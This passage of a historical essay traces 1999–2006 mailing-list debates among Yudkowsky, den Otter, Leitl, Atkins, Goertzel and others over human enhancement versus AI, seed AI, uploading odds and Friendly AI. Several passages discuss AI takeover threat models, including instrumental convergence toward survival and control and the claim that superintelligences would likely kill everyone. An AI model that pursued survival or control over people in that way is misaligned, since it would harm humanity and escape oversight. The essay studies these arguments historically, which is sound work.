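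The historical evidence favoured Hanson, though not conclusively. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, did not speed up. In a later exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that neither trend improved whatever was producing the improvement: "The Flynn effect improves brains, not evolution." He conceded that better hardware had led to better chip-design software, so part of the loop was already closed, and progress still had not accelerated. But nobody had closed the rest of the loop by making engineers more intelligent, so there was no historical evidence of what would happen if someone did.

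Yudkowsky's account of ordinary scientific progress suggests that enhanced humans would progress less explosively than AI. He thought human progress was fairly steady because society contains many uninspired researchers and an occasional genius. Breakthroughs slow as geniuses run out of ideas, until another genius appears and overcomes the obstacles. An AI would be more like a world in which every physicist is Newton, which would quickly use up Newton's ideas and then stop until every physicist became Einstein. Enhanced people would still differ from one another and have the rivalries and attachments to old ideas that he blamed for slowing science.

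Brown tried to turn the effect of enhancement into a formula:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

Here *R* is the resources available to each researcher, *P* the number of researchers, *I* their average intelligence, *T* the current level of technology, and *C* the time and effort they need to communicate. Hanson commented that this assumed progress came mainly from researchers, and suggested testing the claims in a specific mathematical model. The formula also makes enhancement look less special than Brown intended, because raising everyone's intelligence by 10 per cent has the same effect as hiring 10 per cent more researchers. Yudkowsky's case depended on a more intelligent mind being able to notice improvements that no number of duller minds would find, which the formula leaves out.

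Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Their collected debate also contains a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), in which Yudkowsky tried to treat the question more rigorously. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believed in and specify which possible curves history had ruled out. In *New report*, the post announcing the report, he agreed with Sandberg that writers had produced several formulas for sudden economic growth but hardly any formal treatment of Good's intelligence explosion.

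The report established that the two men disagreed about the shape of that curve, but it left the returns themselves as an open question. An answer for software would not have applied to people anyway, because smarter researchers cannot make children grow up faster.

### Which technology would arrive first

On 23 July 1999 Yudkowsky listed the dates he expected if progress continued at its current rate: nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. He used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things atom by atom, and he feared that a war fought with them would destroy humanity. Uploading means copying or transferring a human mind to a computer. He based the 2040 date on a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, which he summarised as forecasting that an effort the size of the Manhattan Project would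 upload one person that year.

If those dates were right, enhancement had to produce results within about fifteen years. Enhanced children had a ten-year lead time, so even a programme that started the next day might be too late. Adults would need only a few months to get used to their altered brains, but Yudkowsky expected much less of them. He thought they would be more self-aware and have more conscious control over their abilities, but would serve mainly as "absolutely trustworthy leaders", not as the AI designers he wanted.

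Bradbury's bet on adult operations by about 2015 would therefore have been of limited use to Yudkowsky even if Bradbury had won. The bet answered Yudkowsky's fear that governments and the public would stop such research. Bradbury believed that about half of intelligence was inherited, and expected parents to want to use the knowledge once scientists had identified the genes. Yudkowsky thought enhancement was more exposed to opposition than AI, because programmers, unlike surgeons, can work in secret over encrypted email. He also predicted that an altered human would provoke more hostility than his work on AI would. The bet failed because in 2015 no surgeon was offering healthy adults an operation to make them more intelligent.

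Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, rejected both Yudkowsky's route to AI and Bradbury's hopes for enhancement. On 1 September 1999 he predicted that enhancement beyond wearable computers would be "very very hard" and that AI coded by hand would never matter. He expected people to succeed by evolving AI on cheap, massively parallel chips. They would write a simple program that could evolve and let many versions compete at high speed. They would not need to understand the resulting minds, just as no understanding was needed for human intelligence to evolve.

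Bradbury objected that researchers had just reported a gene that made mice more intelligent. Leitl replied that even if the technique worked in people and everyone approved of it, the effects would take 25 to 30 years to show, and each further improvement would take another two decades. At that rate, if every round made researchers 10 per cent more capable, doubling their ability would take about 145 years. The method would also do nothing for people already alive.

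Implants looked faster. Bradbury was optimistic about connecting brains to outside computers because simple brain implants already worked and, he thought, needed only much more bandwidth. Leitl asked whether anyone had tried sticking a million wires into a floating balloon made of jelly. He believed useful implants would require nanotechnology and a drug to make adult brains as adaptable as a toddler's. By the time engineers could build such implants, he argued, they could also build blocks of computing circuitry the size of buildings, and somebody would surely use those to create AI. Any technology precise enough to connect a million wires to a brain would also make better computers. This was his best argument against implants, because it does not depend on his dates.

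Leitl's forecast was largely right about AI. Today's leading systems run on massively parallel chips, and their developers neither write the systems' abilities by hand nor fully understand how they work. But developers produced these systems by training networks rather than by simulated evolution. They repeatedly adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, mostly on material that people have written. Leitl also underestimated how much human design the process would involve.

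Brown had reasoned that if intelligence proved too complex and opaque for people to understand, AI would develop slowly and enhanced humans would have a good chance of staying in charge, but if it proved comprehensible, AI would quickly leave humanity behind. Leitl's forecast fit neither case, because he saw that AI could be opaque and still arrive first. Brown also believed that people's decisions would not affect which future they got, which other members of the list had spent the summer disputing.

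### Whether to trust an altered human or a new mind

On 22 July 1999 den Otter, a list member who always put personal survival first, attacked Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself. He called the plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", because nobody could be sure such a mind would care about humans. He wanted a group to develop uploading and transfer all its members at the same time. The next day Paul Hughes (1999) agreed in *IA vs. AI* and asked why supporters of intelligence amplification were in the minority.

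Den Otter's group was meant to solve a problem of trust among people. He trusted no one, and a group that uploaded together would give its members equal chances. In March he had argued that any superintelligence other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would delay the Singularity until he could become one. Yudkowsky pointed out that if everyone reasoned this way, everyone would sabotage everyone else.

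Yudkowsky called the plan absurd because den Otter would have to hold off nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop anyone from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter corrected the first two figures to 25 and 20. Their figures differed because Yudkowsky was counting to 2060, when ordinary people could upload, and den Otter to 2040, when a small group could. A small group would not have to wait as long, but it would exclude almost everyone whose cooperation it needed in the meantime.

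They also disagreed about which kind of mind would be safer once it began to change itself. On 28 July Yudkowsky wrote that, even from a completely selfish point of view, he would rather trust an AI than himself. He argued that human minds are messy and did not evolve to survive changes to their basic structure, so an upgraded person would be much more likely to go insane. On 1 August den Otter answered that an AI would begin as a flawed human creation, and that he saw no reason to trust it more than the people who programmed it.

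Yudkowsky was talking about whether a mind keeps its goals as it changes, while den Otter was talking about whether its goals are good to begin with. A cleanly designed AI might preserve its original goals better than an uploaded human would, but that is an advantage only if its designers chose the right goals. An uploaded human would start with ordinary human concern for others but might lose it. Den Otter thought he could reduce that risk by running slow copies of himself with different settings and keeping the changes that worked, and Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed.

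A week after saying he would trust an AI more than himself, Yudkowsky described enhanced adults as absolutely trustworthy leaders. The two statements are compatible if small changes to a brain are much safer than turning a person into a superintelligence. In the same exchange he distinguished uploading from IA, and he still supported IA as a means to AI. He also offered den Otter advice, brain scans and genetic material for any project of his own. The dispute was therefore about turning people into superintelligences, and it left considerable room for modest enhancement.

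### What the odds depend on

In a message that Hughes quoted on 26 July, Yudkowsky compared the two options with a short calculation. With six billion people alive, he put Den Otter's chance of being among the first six to upload at one in a billion, or 1 per cent on an extremely optimistic estimate. He put the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10 per cent on an extremely pessimistic estimate, and concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI.

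Den Otter replied that the group could have 600 or 6,000 members. He asked whether anyone would enter a machine that killed nine out of ten users and gave the tenth total bliss. He put the chance of survival under his plan at better than 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for the participants. He reasoned that if uploaded people kept their personalities, the altruists among them would protect everybody else, and that if they changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI.

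Yudkowsky's calculation compared two different kinds of probability. The 1 per cent was mainly the chance of reaching one scenario, while the 10 per cent was the chance that another would go well once reached. He drew this distinction himself on 28 July, when he wrote that den Otter was considering how desirable the two outcomes were and ignoring how likely each was to happen before a disaster. But his own 10 per cent left out the chance of completing an AI before a war. On 1 August he put his chance of success at thirty-something per cent, because he needed a technology he expected in 2020 to arrive before one he expected in 2015.

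Multiplying the two chances for each plan gives a fairer comparison. The table rounds Yudkowsky's chance of success to 30 per cent and keeps his 1 per cent for uploading. It uses den Otter's 50 per cent as the chance that uploading then goes well. The middle row uses Yudkowsky's actual estimate of benevolence, which he compared to a coin-flip but said varied from 10 to 70 per cent depending on the day.

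| Plan | Chance of reaching it | Chance it then goes well | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pessimistic estimate | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| AI, coin-flip | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Group uploading | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

With these figures AI remains the better choice unless its chance of being benevolent falls below about 1.7 per cent. In January 2000 den Otter wrote that superintelligences were much more likely than not to kill everyone, but even that would not change the result. To match the coin-flip estimate for AI, his group would need a 30 per cent chance of completing the uploads, and his claim of 50 per cent overall requires both of his chances to be at least 50 per cent. He argued that Yudkowsky was helping to keep the chance of completing the uploads low, because uploading might become the more likely route if leading AI researchers switched to it. Yudkowsky did not believe any number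 of converts could close a gap of twenty years.

The table assumes, as Yudkowsky did, that humanity dies if neither plan succeeds. Den Otter did not accept this. If *s* is the chance of surviving without either one, then a plan with chance *p* of being reached and chance *q* of going well changes humanity's chance of survival by

*p* × (*q* − *s*).

If *s* is 20 per cent, pursuing AI with a 10 per cent chance of benevolence lowers the chance of survival by 3 percentage points, while uploading raises it by 0.3 points. With the 50 per cent estimate, AI raises it by 9 points. Pursuing AI therefore improves the chance of survival only if AI is more likely to go well than humanity is to survive without it. If it is less likely to, then the more likely the attempt to build AI is to succeed, the lower the chance of survival.

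Den Otter identified this input when he wrote that everything depended on how likely a nuclear or nanotechnological war was within thirty years, and how much damage it would do. He noted that nobody had fought a nuclear war in the fifty years the technology had existed, and thought most people would survive one, whereas a hostile AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons are slow and expensive to build, and that two large powers held each other in check. With nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could produce a full arsenal of self-replicating machines within hours, and no balance of power would restrain him.

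The nanotechnology that Yudkowsky feared did not arrive in 2015 and still does not exist, so he was wrong about the danger that made AI so urgent. But den Otter still could not count on a high value of *s*, because other people would keep trying to build AI while his group waited for uploading, and he would have to stop them. He said that stopping Yudkowsky would not be hard. Yudkowsky answered that a bullet would delay AI by only a few years and would also kill someone who was working on enhancement and studying the motives of AIs.

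The two men returned to the odds in March 2000, when Yudkowsky gave 30 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for uploading. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". He derived the 0.1 per cent from the assumption that only one member of a group of a thousand could prevail. Den Otter replied that in that case the first figure could be anything, including less than 0.1 per cent. He could also have pressed harder on the second, which holds only if uploaded people cannot share power, because he had said all along that they would probably compromise.

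### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

In July 1999 Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence". By altruism he meant choosing whatever is right without giving one's own interests special weight, rather than kindness. He thought selfishness was a more complicated emotion that evolution had added, so a mind built from scratch should lack it unless somebody put it in. He still put the chance that a superintelligence would be benevolent at 50 per cent, partly because he saw no clear evidence either way in the sky. Older civilisations, he reasoned, should have produced superintelligences long ago, but none had consumed the Earth or sent robots to help it.

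Den Otter argued that whatever a mind wants, it must survive to get it, so it will seek control over its surroundings and treat other minds as threats. Yudkowsky answered that survival is a means to most goals but not all, and that a means is not an end in itself. He was right, but a mind with no selfish feelings could still remove people because they were in the way of some other goal. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general point that minds with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Max More had offered den Otter a different objection, in a message that Yudkowsky later quoted. More thought that even superintelligences would benefit from cooperation and exchange, because none would be omnipotent.

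By March 2000 Yudkowsky was preparing for the possibility that he was wrong about the default. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) reasoned that if all advanced minds arrive at the same ultimate goals, nobody can change that, and humans who became superintelligent would arrive at those goals too. If they do not, he reasoned, designers can give an AI its initial instructions. He proposed a "Sysop", a single ruling mind that would let everyone upload and upgrade but prevent them from harming one another. Den Otter suggested building three to ten Sysops and having them vote, as the multiple computers on a passenger jet do.

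Yudkowsky later gave up the belief that intelligence brings altruism with it. He also gave up his indifference to human survival, which in 1999 he had written was not his job to care about. The Friendly AI project did care about it, and assumed that a superintelligence would be good for humans only if its makers knew how to give it the right goals. A coin-flip was no longer a reasonable estimate of the odds for an AI whose makers had not solved that problem, and reaching superintelligence sooner was no longer an advantage in itself.

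## 2000–2006: Human enhancement on SL4 and in the Singularity Institute's plans

Once Yudkowsky could no longer count on intelligence to bring altruism, supporters of enhancement could argue that the new Singularity Institute should start with people, many of whom already care about others. Samantha Atkins (not one of the Institute's two founders named Atkins) made this case on the Extropians list in September 2000. She proposed that volunteers gradually add hardware and software to themselves, first outside the body, then more closely connected to it, and finally inside it. She thought this was the best way to keep humans in the process, and that the resulting minds would be reasonably likely to care about humanity.

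### Gradual augmentation and its critics

On 27 September, in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Leitl (2000) gave four objections to the method. It would be slow. It would be technically demanding, because implants have to survive in living tissue, and it would probably need nanotechnology. Brain surgery was risky and raised serious ethical problems. Joining nerve cells to digital circuits would also require a very good understanding of the brain.

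Leitl conceded that the method would work in principle but, as in 1999, expected people to evolve an AI first. He thought molecular circuits would make this possible within 20 to 30 years, and that augmentation would have barely progressed by then. The AI would then improve itself so fast that augmented people would fall as far behind as everyone else.

Atkins (2000) replied the same day and argued that people were already augmenting themselves bit by bit, with devices they carried in bags and pockets. Many people expected office workers to be online almost continuously by 2009. She thought AI was at least as demanding as augmentation. She wasn't sure humans were bright or cooperative enough to build it, so they might have to become smarter first. She said she would be very surprised if implantable memory modules and logic processors were not available within Leitl's 20 to 30 years.

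That period is now almost over. Atkins was right about portable devices such as phones, which avoid Leitl's objections because they don't require surgery. But Leitl was right about brain implants, which help some paralysed patients control computers but which no healthy person can buy for extra memory. People with ordinary brains built today's AI, using far better tools than anyone had in 2000. If those tools count as augmentation, this supports Atkins, but it also means that augmentation brought AI closer without enabling people to keep up with it.

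Another contributor, J. R. Molloy, suggested that augmented people could watch for runaway AIs. Leitl objected that their biological parts would make them too slow. On 28 September Atkins (2000) replied that an augmented person could direct several software agents running at full speed and supply only the higher-level judgement. The person would still limit the gain. If human judgement takes up a share *h* of the original working time, even infinitely fast agents make the whole job only 1/*h* times faster, or ten times faster if that share is a tenth. An AI that supplies its own judgement has no such limit. Atkins claimed only that her arrangement would be the best available until somebody built a human-level AI.

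Leitl also doubted that minds of human origin would stay human. He expected uploaded people and artificial minds to evolve until nobody could tell them apart, though uploaded people would change more slowly because of their "evolutionary ballast". The compassion Atkins wanted to preserve might well be part of that ballast. Her hope therefore depended on a slow transition, in which people did not have to compete for survival with faster minds. She did not claim to know how to arrange one, but thought it best to plan for it, since that might give people a little more control for a little longer.

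The argument resumed in May 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *making microsingularities* that a significant faction considered the slow Singularity "silly". He contrasted gradual augmentation through expensive implants with a Friendly superintelligence that would not care about money. He expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to join the "transhuman club" on the same day he did. Atkins (2001) replied that the fast route assumed a good deal of magic, because people would have to build a true AI, make it superintelligent and ensure that it was wise and friendly, and any miscalculation would be completely catastrophic. She conceded that gradual augmentation would also involve much suffering and some danger of cataclysm, but argued that a few people would not be imposing it on everyone else.

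Each had found a real weakness in the other's plan. Expensive implants would go first to the rich, who might become the sinister elite that one of Vinge's reviewers feared. Equal access to a superintelligence is worth having only if the superintelligence is Friendly, and a few programmers would decide for everyone whether to take that risk.

By March 2002 Leitl had moved closer to Atkins on what people should do first. In *Revolting AI*, Leitl (2002) wrote that he did not oppose AI as such and that it was inevitable in the long run. But he opposed any attempt to build a self-improving AI while humanity was so exposed, with large numbers of slow-thinking people tied to one ecosystem on one planet. He wanted protective steps, including enhancing people, and "offensive" steps aimed at the ways an AI might emerge or somebody might create one. He had forecast in 2000 that AI would arrive before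 enhancement had made much progress, so by that forecast the protective steps could work only if the offensive ones delayed AI for decades. He offered to send a list of measures but did not include it in the message.

### Genes, linked brains and uploads

Mark Walker preferred to start with genetics. In November 2001 he argued that work on smarter children could begin "right after lunch", given resources and the sort of political enthusiasm that put men on the moon. He saw it as insurance in case humans turned out to be unable to create AI. It would also be easier to explain to the public, because the Singularity Institute had to persuade people that both superintelligence and AI were possible, while advocates of enhancement had to persuade them only of the first.

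Replying to Walker on 29 November in *Intelligence enhancement*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that biologists could alter DNA at will only in the sense that programmers can write any sequence of ones and zeros. In both cases the hard part is knowing which sequence produces intelligence. Programmers can quickly turn new code into a running program, test it and correct the errors, but in genetic engineering, he wrote, "your compile-build-debug cycle is 14 years long, and illegal". At that pace, a programme that began the next day would have produced its first results in about 2016, with the second due in about 2030.

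The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because geneticists can learn by comparing the genes of people who already exist, as well as from the children they alter. Later proposals for raising intelligence through genetics rely on this method.

Yudkowsky himself suggested linking the brains of two or more adults with electrodes. He considered this illegal too, but "in no wise immoral", presumably because adults can consent, unlike the infants in his earlier programme. He had in mind an electrode from Neural Signals, a company that the neurologist Philip Kennedy founded. The electrode is a tiny glass cone containing wires and substances that encourage nerve fibres to grow inside, which keeps it in contact with the same cells for years. In the late 1990s a paralysed patient used one to move a cursor on a screen. The device only read signals, and Yudkowsky wanted a version with "write access"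 that could also stimulate cells.

The plan also assumed that the neurobiologist William Calvin was right about how the brain represents ideas. Calvin's theory starts from minicolumns, thin columns of about a hundred nerve cells that run through the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Some of these cells have sideways branches that skip their near neighbours and connect with cells about half a millimetre away. Cells at that distance excite one another, begin to fire together and recruit more cells at the same spacing, until the synchronised cells form a grid of triangles. Many such grids overlap, and Calvin argued that the smallest patch containing one point from each is a hexagon about half a millimetre across. The pattern of firing within the hexagon, rather like a short tune, stands for a word, an object or a movement. It copies itself into neighbouring hexagons and competes with other patterns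 for space.

Yudkowsky proposed to place the electrodes in matching hexagonal grids in each person's brain and synchronize the grids. If Calvin was right, a pattern from one brain would appear in the other much as if a neighbouring patch of cortex had sent it. The pattern would mean nothing at first, because two people have no reason to use the same pattern for the same idea. Yudkowsky hoped, "on the off-chance", that the two brains would learn to decode each other's patterns. If pairs were not transhuman enough, he would try grids of 64 people.

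The second brain would do a job that Yudkowsky had previously wanted a computer to do. In September 2000 Leitl had added three items to his earlier list of what a useful implant would need: a massive adaptive processor to handle the signals, heavy training, and surgery as routine as filling a tooth. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Ray Kurzweil piece in Business 2.0*, agreed and added that the processor should simulate realistic nerve cells in Calvin's arrangement. Another person's brain already has real nerve cells in that arrangement. Yudkowsky also argued that the first such link could be worth almost any price, because "sometimes one mind is enough".

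Even if Calvin was right, the link would be narrow. The human cortex covers roughly 2,000 square centimetres, enough for about a million of his hexagons, and a surgeon could reach only a few of them. The two halves of a single brain are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres and have developed together since before birth. A few hundred electrodes between two adults seem more likely to give them a new way to send messages than to merge them into a single, deeper mind. Yudkowsky's case against Hanson and Brown had depended on the claim that a more intelligent mind would notice what no number of duller minds would find. By that standard, two people of ordinary intelligence would still have ordinary intelligence however well they communicated. Neuroscientists have not confirmed Calvin's theory, and no surgeon has linked two people in this way.

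Yudkowsky called uploading "post-Singularity technology" and did not consider it a rival to AI. One reason, which he had given in March 1999, was that he thought it would take a transhuman to upload a human, if only "to straighten out the architecture change" between a brain and a computer.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Whether altered brains could start an intelligence explosion depends on what the alteration changes. In a February 2002 post to SL4, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described three kinds of self-modification. A human brain can learn new ways of learning, but its basic learning mechanisms stay fixed. An "uber-brain" could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. A still more flexible brain could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

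In *Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) classed ordinary learning as weak self-improvement and the two more radical kinds as strong. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process adds to a growing store of material. Human brains add to culture, and culture makes further discoveries easier, but the brains don't change. Evolution likewise accumulated useful genes in our ancestors without becoming a more powerful process. In strong self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements also improves.

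A simple equation shows why this matters. Let *K* be the amount of knowledge or ability that has accumulated, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*K*/d*t* = *a* × *K*.

If the brain doesn't change, *a* is constant and *K* grows exponentially, which is roughly how Yudkowsky described both culture and human evolution. If a mind can change its own *a*, growth can be faster or slower than exponential, depending on whether ability or difficulty grows faster, as in Hanson's argument with Brown. Yudkowsky concluded only that a self-enhancing mind might grow more slowly than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later.

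By this test, education and Engelbart's better tools are weak self-improvement. A surgeon or geneticist who alters a brain changes the hardware, but this becomes strong self-improvement only if the enhanced people then improve themselves or the next generation. Linking two brains would change the hardware once, and any further improvement would have to come from ordinary learning.

Christian Szegedy, then at the University of Bonn, doubted that Goertzel's distinctions meant much. Szegedy (2002) pointed out in the same thread that almost any reasonably complex system can compute whatever another can, so two systems can differ only in efficiency, and it is extremely hard to prove that a system cannot do a task faster. He was right that nobody would soon express the distinctions mathematically. But enhancement is largely about efficiency. A person doing one step a second with pencil and paper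 would need about 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a chip that does a billion steps a second.

Software is not automatically capable of strong self-improvement either. In June 2002 Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about whether an AI would first master programming or human language. Yudkowsky expected programming to come first, because an AI "lives right next to source code". Goertzel (2002), in *Seed AI*, thought programming takes much more complex reasoning than conversation, and that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite itself.

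Goertzel was right that AI would overtake human enhancement. It did so without the feedback loop that was supposed to give it the lead. For years human engineers improved language models from the outside, which is weak self-improvement by Yudkowsky's test. AI's shorter design cycle was enough to put it ahead, since engineers can train and test a new system in months.

### The Stock–Kurzweil debate

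In April 2002 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, held a debate in Palo Alto called "BioFuture vs. MachineFuture". Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA, expected parents to choose genes that would protect their children from disease, lengthen their lives and influence their abilities. He thought neither governments nor religious groups could stop them. He also expected people to mostly wear computers rather than implant them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to make computing inside the brain routine by 2030, and the non-biological part of a person's mind to be far more powerful than the biological part by 2040.

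Stock told the audience he would not have brain surgery to install "the moral equivalent of an electronic toaster", according to Reason's *What's the purpose of life?*. Kurzweil answered that nanotechnology does not have biology's profound limits, and that doctors were already putting computers into people's brains without protests. Leon Fuerth, who had been Al Gore's national security adviser, warned in a later session that most Americans would not tolerate an elite uploading itself. Stock's forecast has held up better, since people carry and wear computers, and implanting them is not close to routine.

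Yudkowsky was in the audience and thought Kurzweil lost. Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians in *BioLuddites publish primer on Enhancement Wars* that Kurzweil argued people and machines would merge throughout and AI would never pull ahead. Stock argued that AI would pull far ahead, but that humans would still have only biology because uploads and brain interfaces were so difficult. Stock granted that such AIs would exist and want to help people. Yudkowsky and others asked why the AIs could not then solve uploading, which might be hard only for humans. If they could, strong human enhancement would come after superintelligence and depend on its goodwill.

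Other members of the list judged the contest differently. Finney (2002), who had not attended, expected machines to advance much faster than biology. He argued that doctors must be very confident that a genetic change will help, because an unborn child cannot consent. He thought genetics would need several generations to produce posthumans, while direct links between brains and computers could come with nanotechnology, around 2020. Bradbury (2002), who was there, found Kurzweil's arguments more concrete but expected Stock's to persuade more people, because people would trust an enhanced human before an "alien" AI. He added that the threat of amoral AIs might eventually convince many people to upload so they could compete with them on equal terms.

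Atkins (2002) objected that nobody had defined the "importance" under debate. She thought AI would win easily if it meant the number and scope of discoveries. Even if it meant what mattered most to people, she thought implants and medical nanotechnology would do more for them than genetics.

On 15 June Yudkowsky explained to SL4 why he did not believe in Kurzweil's smooth merger. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he recalled asking Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. His timetable allowed a decade between the first $1,000 computer with the power of one human brain and the first with the power of a thousand. If progress depended only on how fast designers think, designers a thousand times faster would do a decade's work in less than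 four days.

Faster minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments. Kurzweil's reply that progress would follow a steady curve also makes sense if each doubling is so much harder than the last that only faster minds can maintain the pace. But Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was treating implants, uploads and superintelligent AIs as ordinary products that don't change the industry making them. The disagreement matters for human enhancement because people would have decades to merge with their machines on Kurzweil's curve, but might have only days if progress accelerated sharply.

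### Changing everyone, or changing oneself

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) considered altering human genes or brains for a different purpose, to weaken the impulse to destroy. He feared that technology might one day make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. He thought altering people was more promising than renouncing technology or reforming culture, because he did not believe that education could remove violence and dishonesty from human nature. He also favoured two remedies involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People could let AGIs take charge of dangerous technologies, or build AGIs that would guard humanity without improving themselves.

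He could not tell whether altering brains was scientifically easier than building AGI, his own field. But he thought it would be very hard to spread such alterations through the human race because so many people considered them wrong, whereas a small group could build AGI and transform the world even if most people disliked the idea. He added that a detailed understanding of the brain would let engineers imitate human intelligence in software, so advances in biology were likely to lead to AGI anyway.

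The point about refusal is strong for Goertzel's own purpose. If one person in a million wanted to destroy the world, there were about 6,400 such people in 2004, and a programme that altered 99 per cent of humanity at random would have missed about 64 of them. The point is not an argument against enhancing a few researchers, because nobody else would have to accept the treatment. Goertzel saw a small group's power to act for everyone as a practical advantage of AGI, but it was one of Atkins's main objections to AGI.

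A researcher who altered their own mind would run other risks. In the autumn of 2004, members of SL4 discussed Bostrom's essay on how the evolution of future minds could end badly. Jeff Medina suggested that when pain disrupts someone's thinking, the fault lies in the association between pain and behaviour rather than in the experience itself. Michael Wilson (2004) replied in *The Future of Human Evolution* on 1 October that nobody can re-engineer such associations without changing the experience, because they are a large part of what defines it. He added that nobody could rely on the effects staying where they were wanted in a brain made of "nasty hacks". He did not oppose altering the brain, but he wanted people to be "absolutely sure" what they were doing before they started. Yudkowsky's 1996 plan to block the signal by which frustration leads to boredom was a change of this kind.

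Sebastian Hagen had written that soon after uploading he might turn himself into a mind that was all work and no fun. Wilson pointed out that Hagen could do this by losing his desire for leisure, which would change his goals, or by removing his subjective experience, which would change how he reasoned. Without subjective experience he would lose ordinary empathy, because people understand others' feelings partly through their own. This is a problem for Atkins's hope that augmentation would preserve compassion. Someone who keeps choosing the more efficient design could give up compassion even with no rival forcing them to, and might then be unable to recognize the loss.

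### Why Yudkowsky expected AI first

Yudkowsky (2006) set out his own position in a draft of 31 August 2006, which he announced as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published it in *Global Catastrophic Risks* as the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".

Yudkowsky believed that humanity would either become smarter or go extinct. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a species must keep its annual risk of extinction below about one in 1.4 million. He did not think that minds like those in the history books could ever be that careful. He thought the solution was smarter minds, which people would probably reach through AI.

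He asked whether people could take another path before asking whether they should, so as not to become attached to an option that did not exist. His test case was a person scanned neuron by neuron, run on a computer and gradually upgraded. The computer would need considerably more computing power than the brain, because it would have to reproduce every accidental biological detail that affects thought. The scan would most probably require nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together. Researchers would already have had extremely detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years before the scan. To upgrade the scanned mind, they would also have to understand how the parts of the brain contribute to intelligence.

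Yudkowsky argued that by then they would have vastly more computing power than they needed to build an AI, and probably far better cognitive science too. He compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and said it would be easier to build the 747 and have it upgrade the bird. He has kept to this view. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, which could not have competed with the Model T.

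The argument is convincing for uploads, but genetics and drugs don't need nanotechnology or enormous computers. Yudkowsky had a different argument against these more modest methods. He wrote that on a scale from amoeba to human, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is far easier than raising a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, and a drug that makes nobody substantially smarter than Einstein gives humanity no significant new ability to deal with the risk of extinction.

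This underrates the value of having more very intelligent people. A treatment that raised everyone's IQ by one standard deviation would increase the share of people above 160 from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 740. With more than forty times as many such people to recruit, a field might solve problems that defeat it now, even if none of them were smarter than Einstein. In 1998 Yudkowsky himself had attributed much of scientific progress to the occasional genius.

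He also doubted that enhancement would be safer than AI. He still feared that upgraded people would go insane, since a mere change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia, and that an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He granted that a nice human already has the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply. But he thought designers could give an AI a stable way of improving itself and large margins of safety, which evolution did not give the brain.

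Whether AI has that advantage depends on how people build it. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque and described a nightmare in which all the mature, powerful techniques led to unfriendly AI, and building a Friendly one would require redoing decades of work. Developers later built the leading systems from neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before strong human enhancement, but his comparison of the dangers assumed a transparent, stable design that these systems lack.

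He still worked on AI mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time, and he added that even augmented geniuses would need years to learn their subject. He was not strongly confident of this, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found an easier and safer technique that was powerful enough to matter. But he would not stop work on Friendly AI to wait for augmented humans, because waiting could be fatal if AI proved easier than enhancement, and the work would have done no harm if AI proved far harder.

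That reasoning assumes that work on Friendly AI does not bring unfriendly AI closer. The Singularity Institute had begun as a project to speed AI up, and a design for a self-improving mind would be useful to people who cared less about the mind's goals. Research on goals alone would carry less of that risk. Leitl proposed holding AI back until people were less vulnerable, but Yudkowsky thought that slowing a dangerous technology was difficult and stopping one was usually impossible, because everybody would have to agree. He also rejected Atkins's advice to plan for a slow transition. He argued that a plan that depends on slow growth fails catastrophically if growth is fast, whereas preparations for fast growth should still be useful if it is slow.

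Yudkowsky therefore held that any enhancement meant to reduce the risk of extinction had to produce a sane, benevolent mind that was smarter than human. For anything less, he asked whether the same time and effort would be better spent finding an extremely smart living person and setting them to work on the problem.

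## From 2003: Training and recruiting exceptional people

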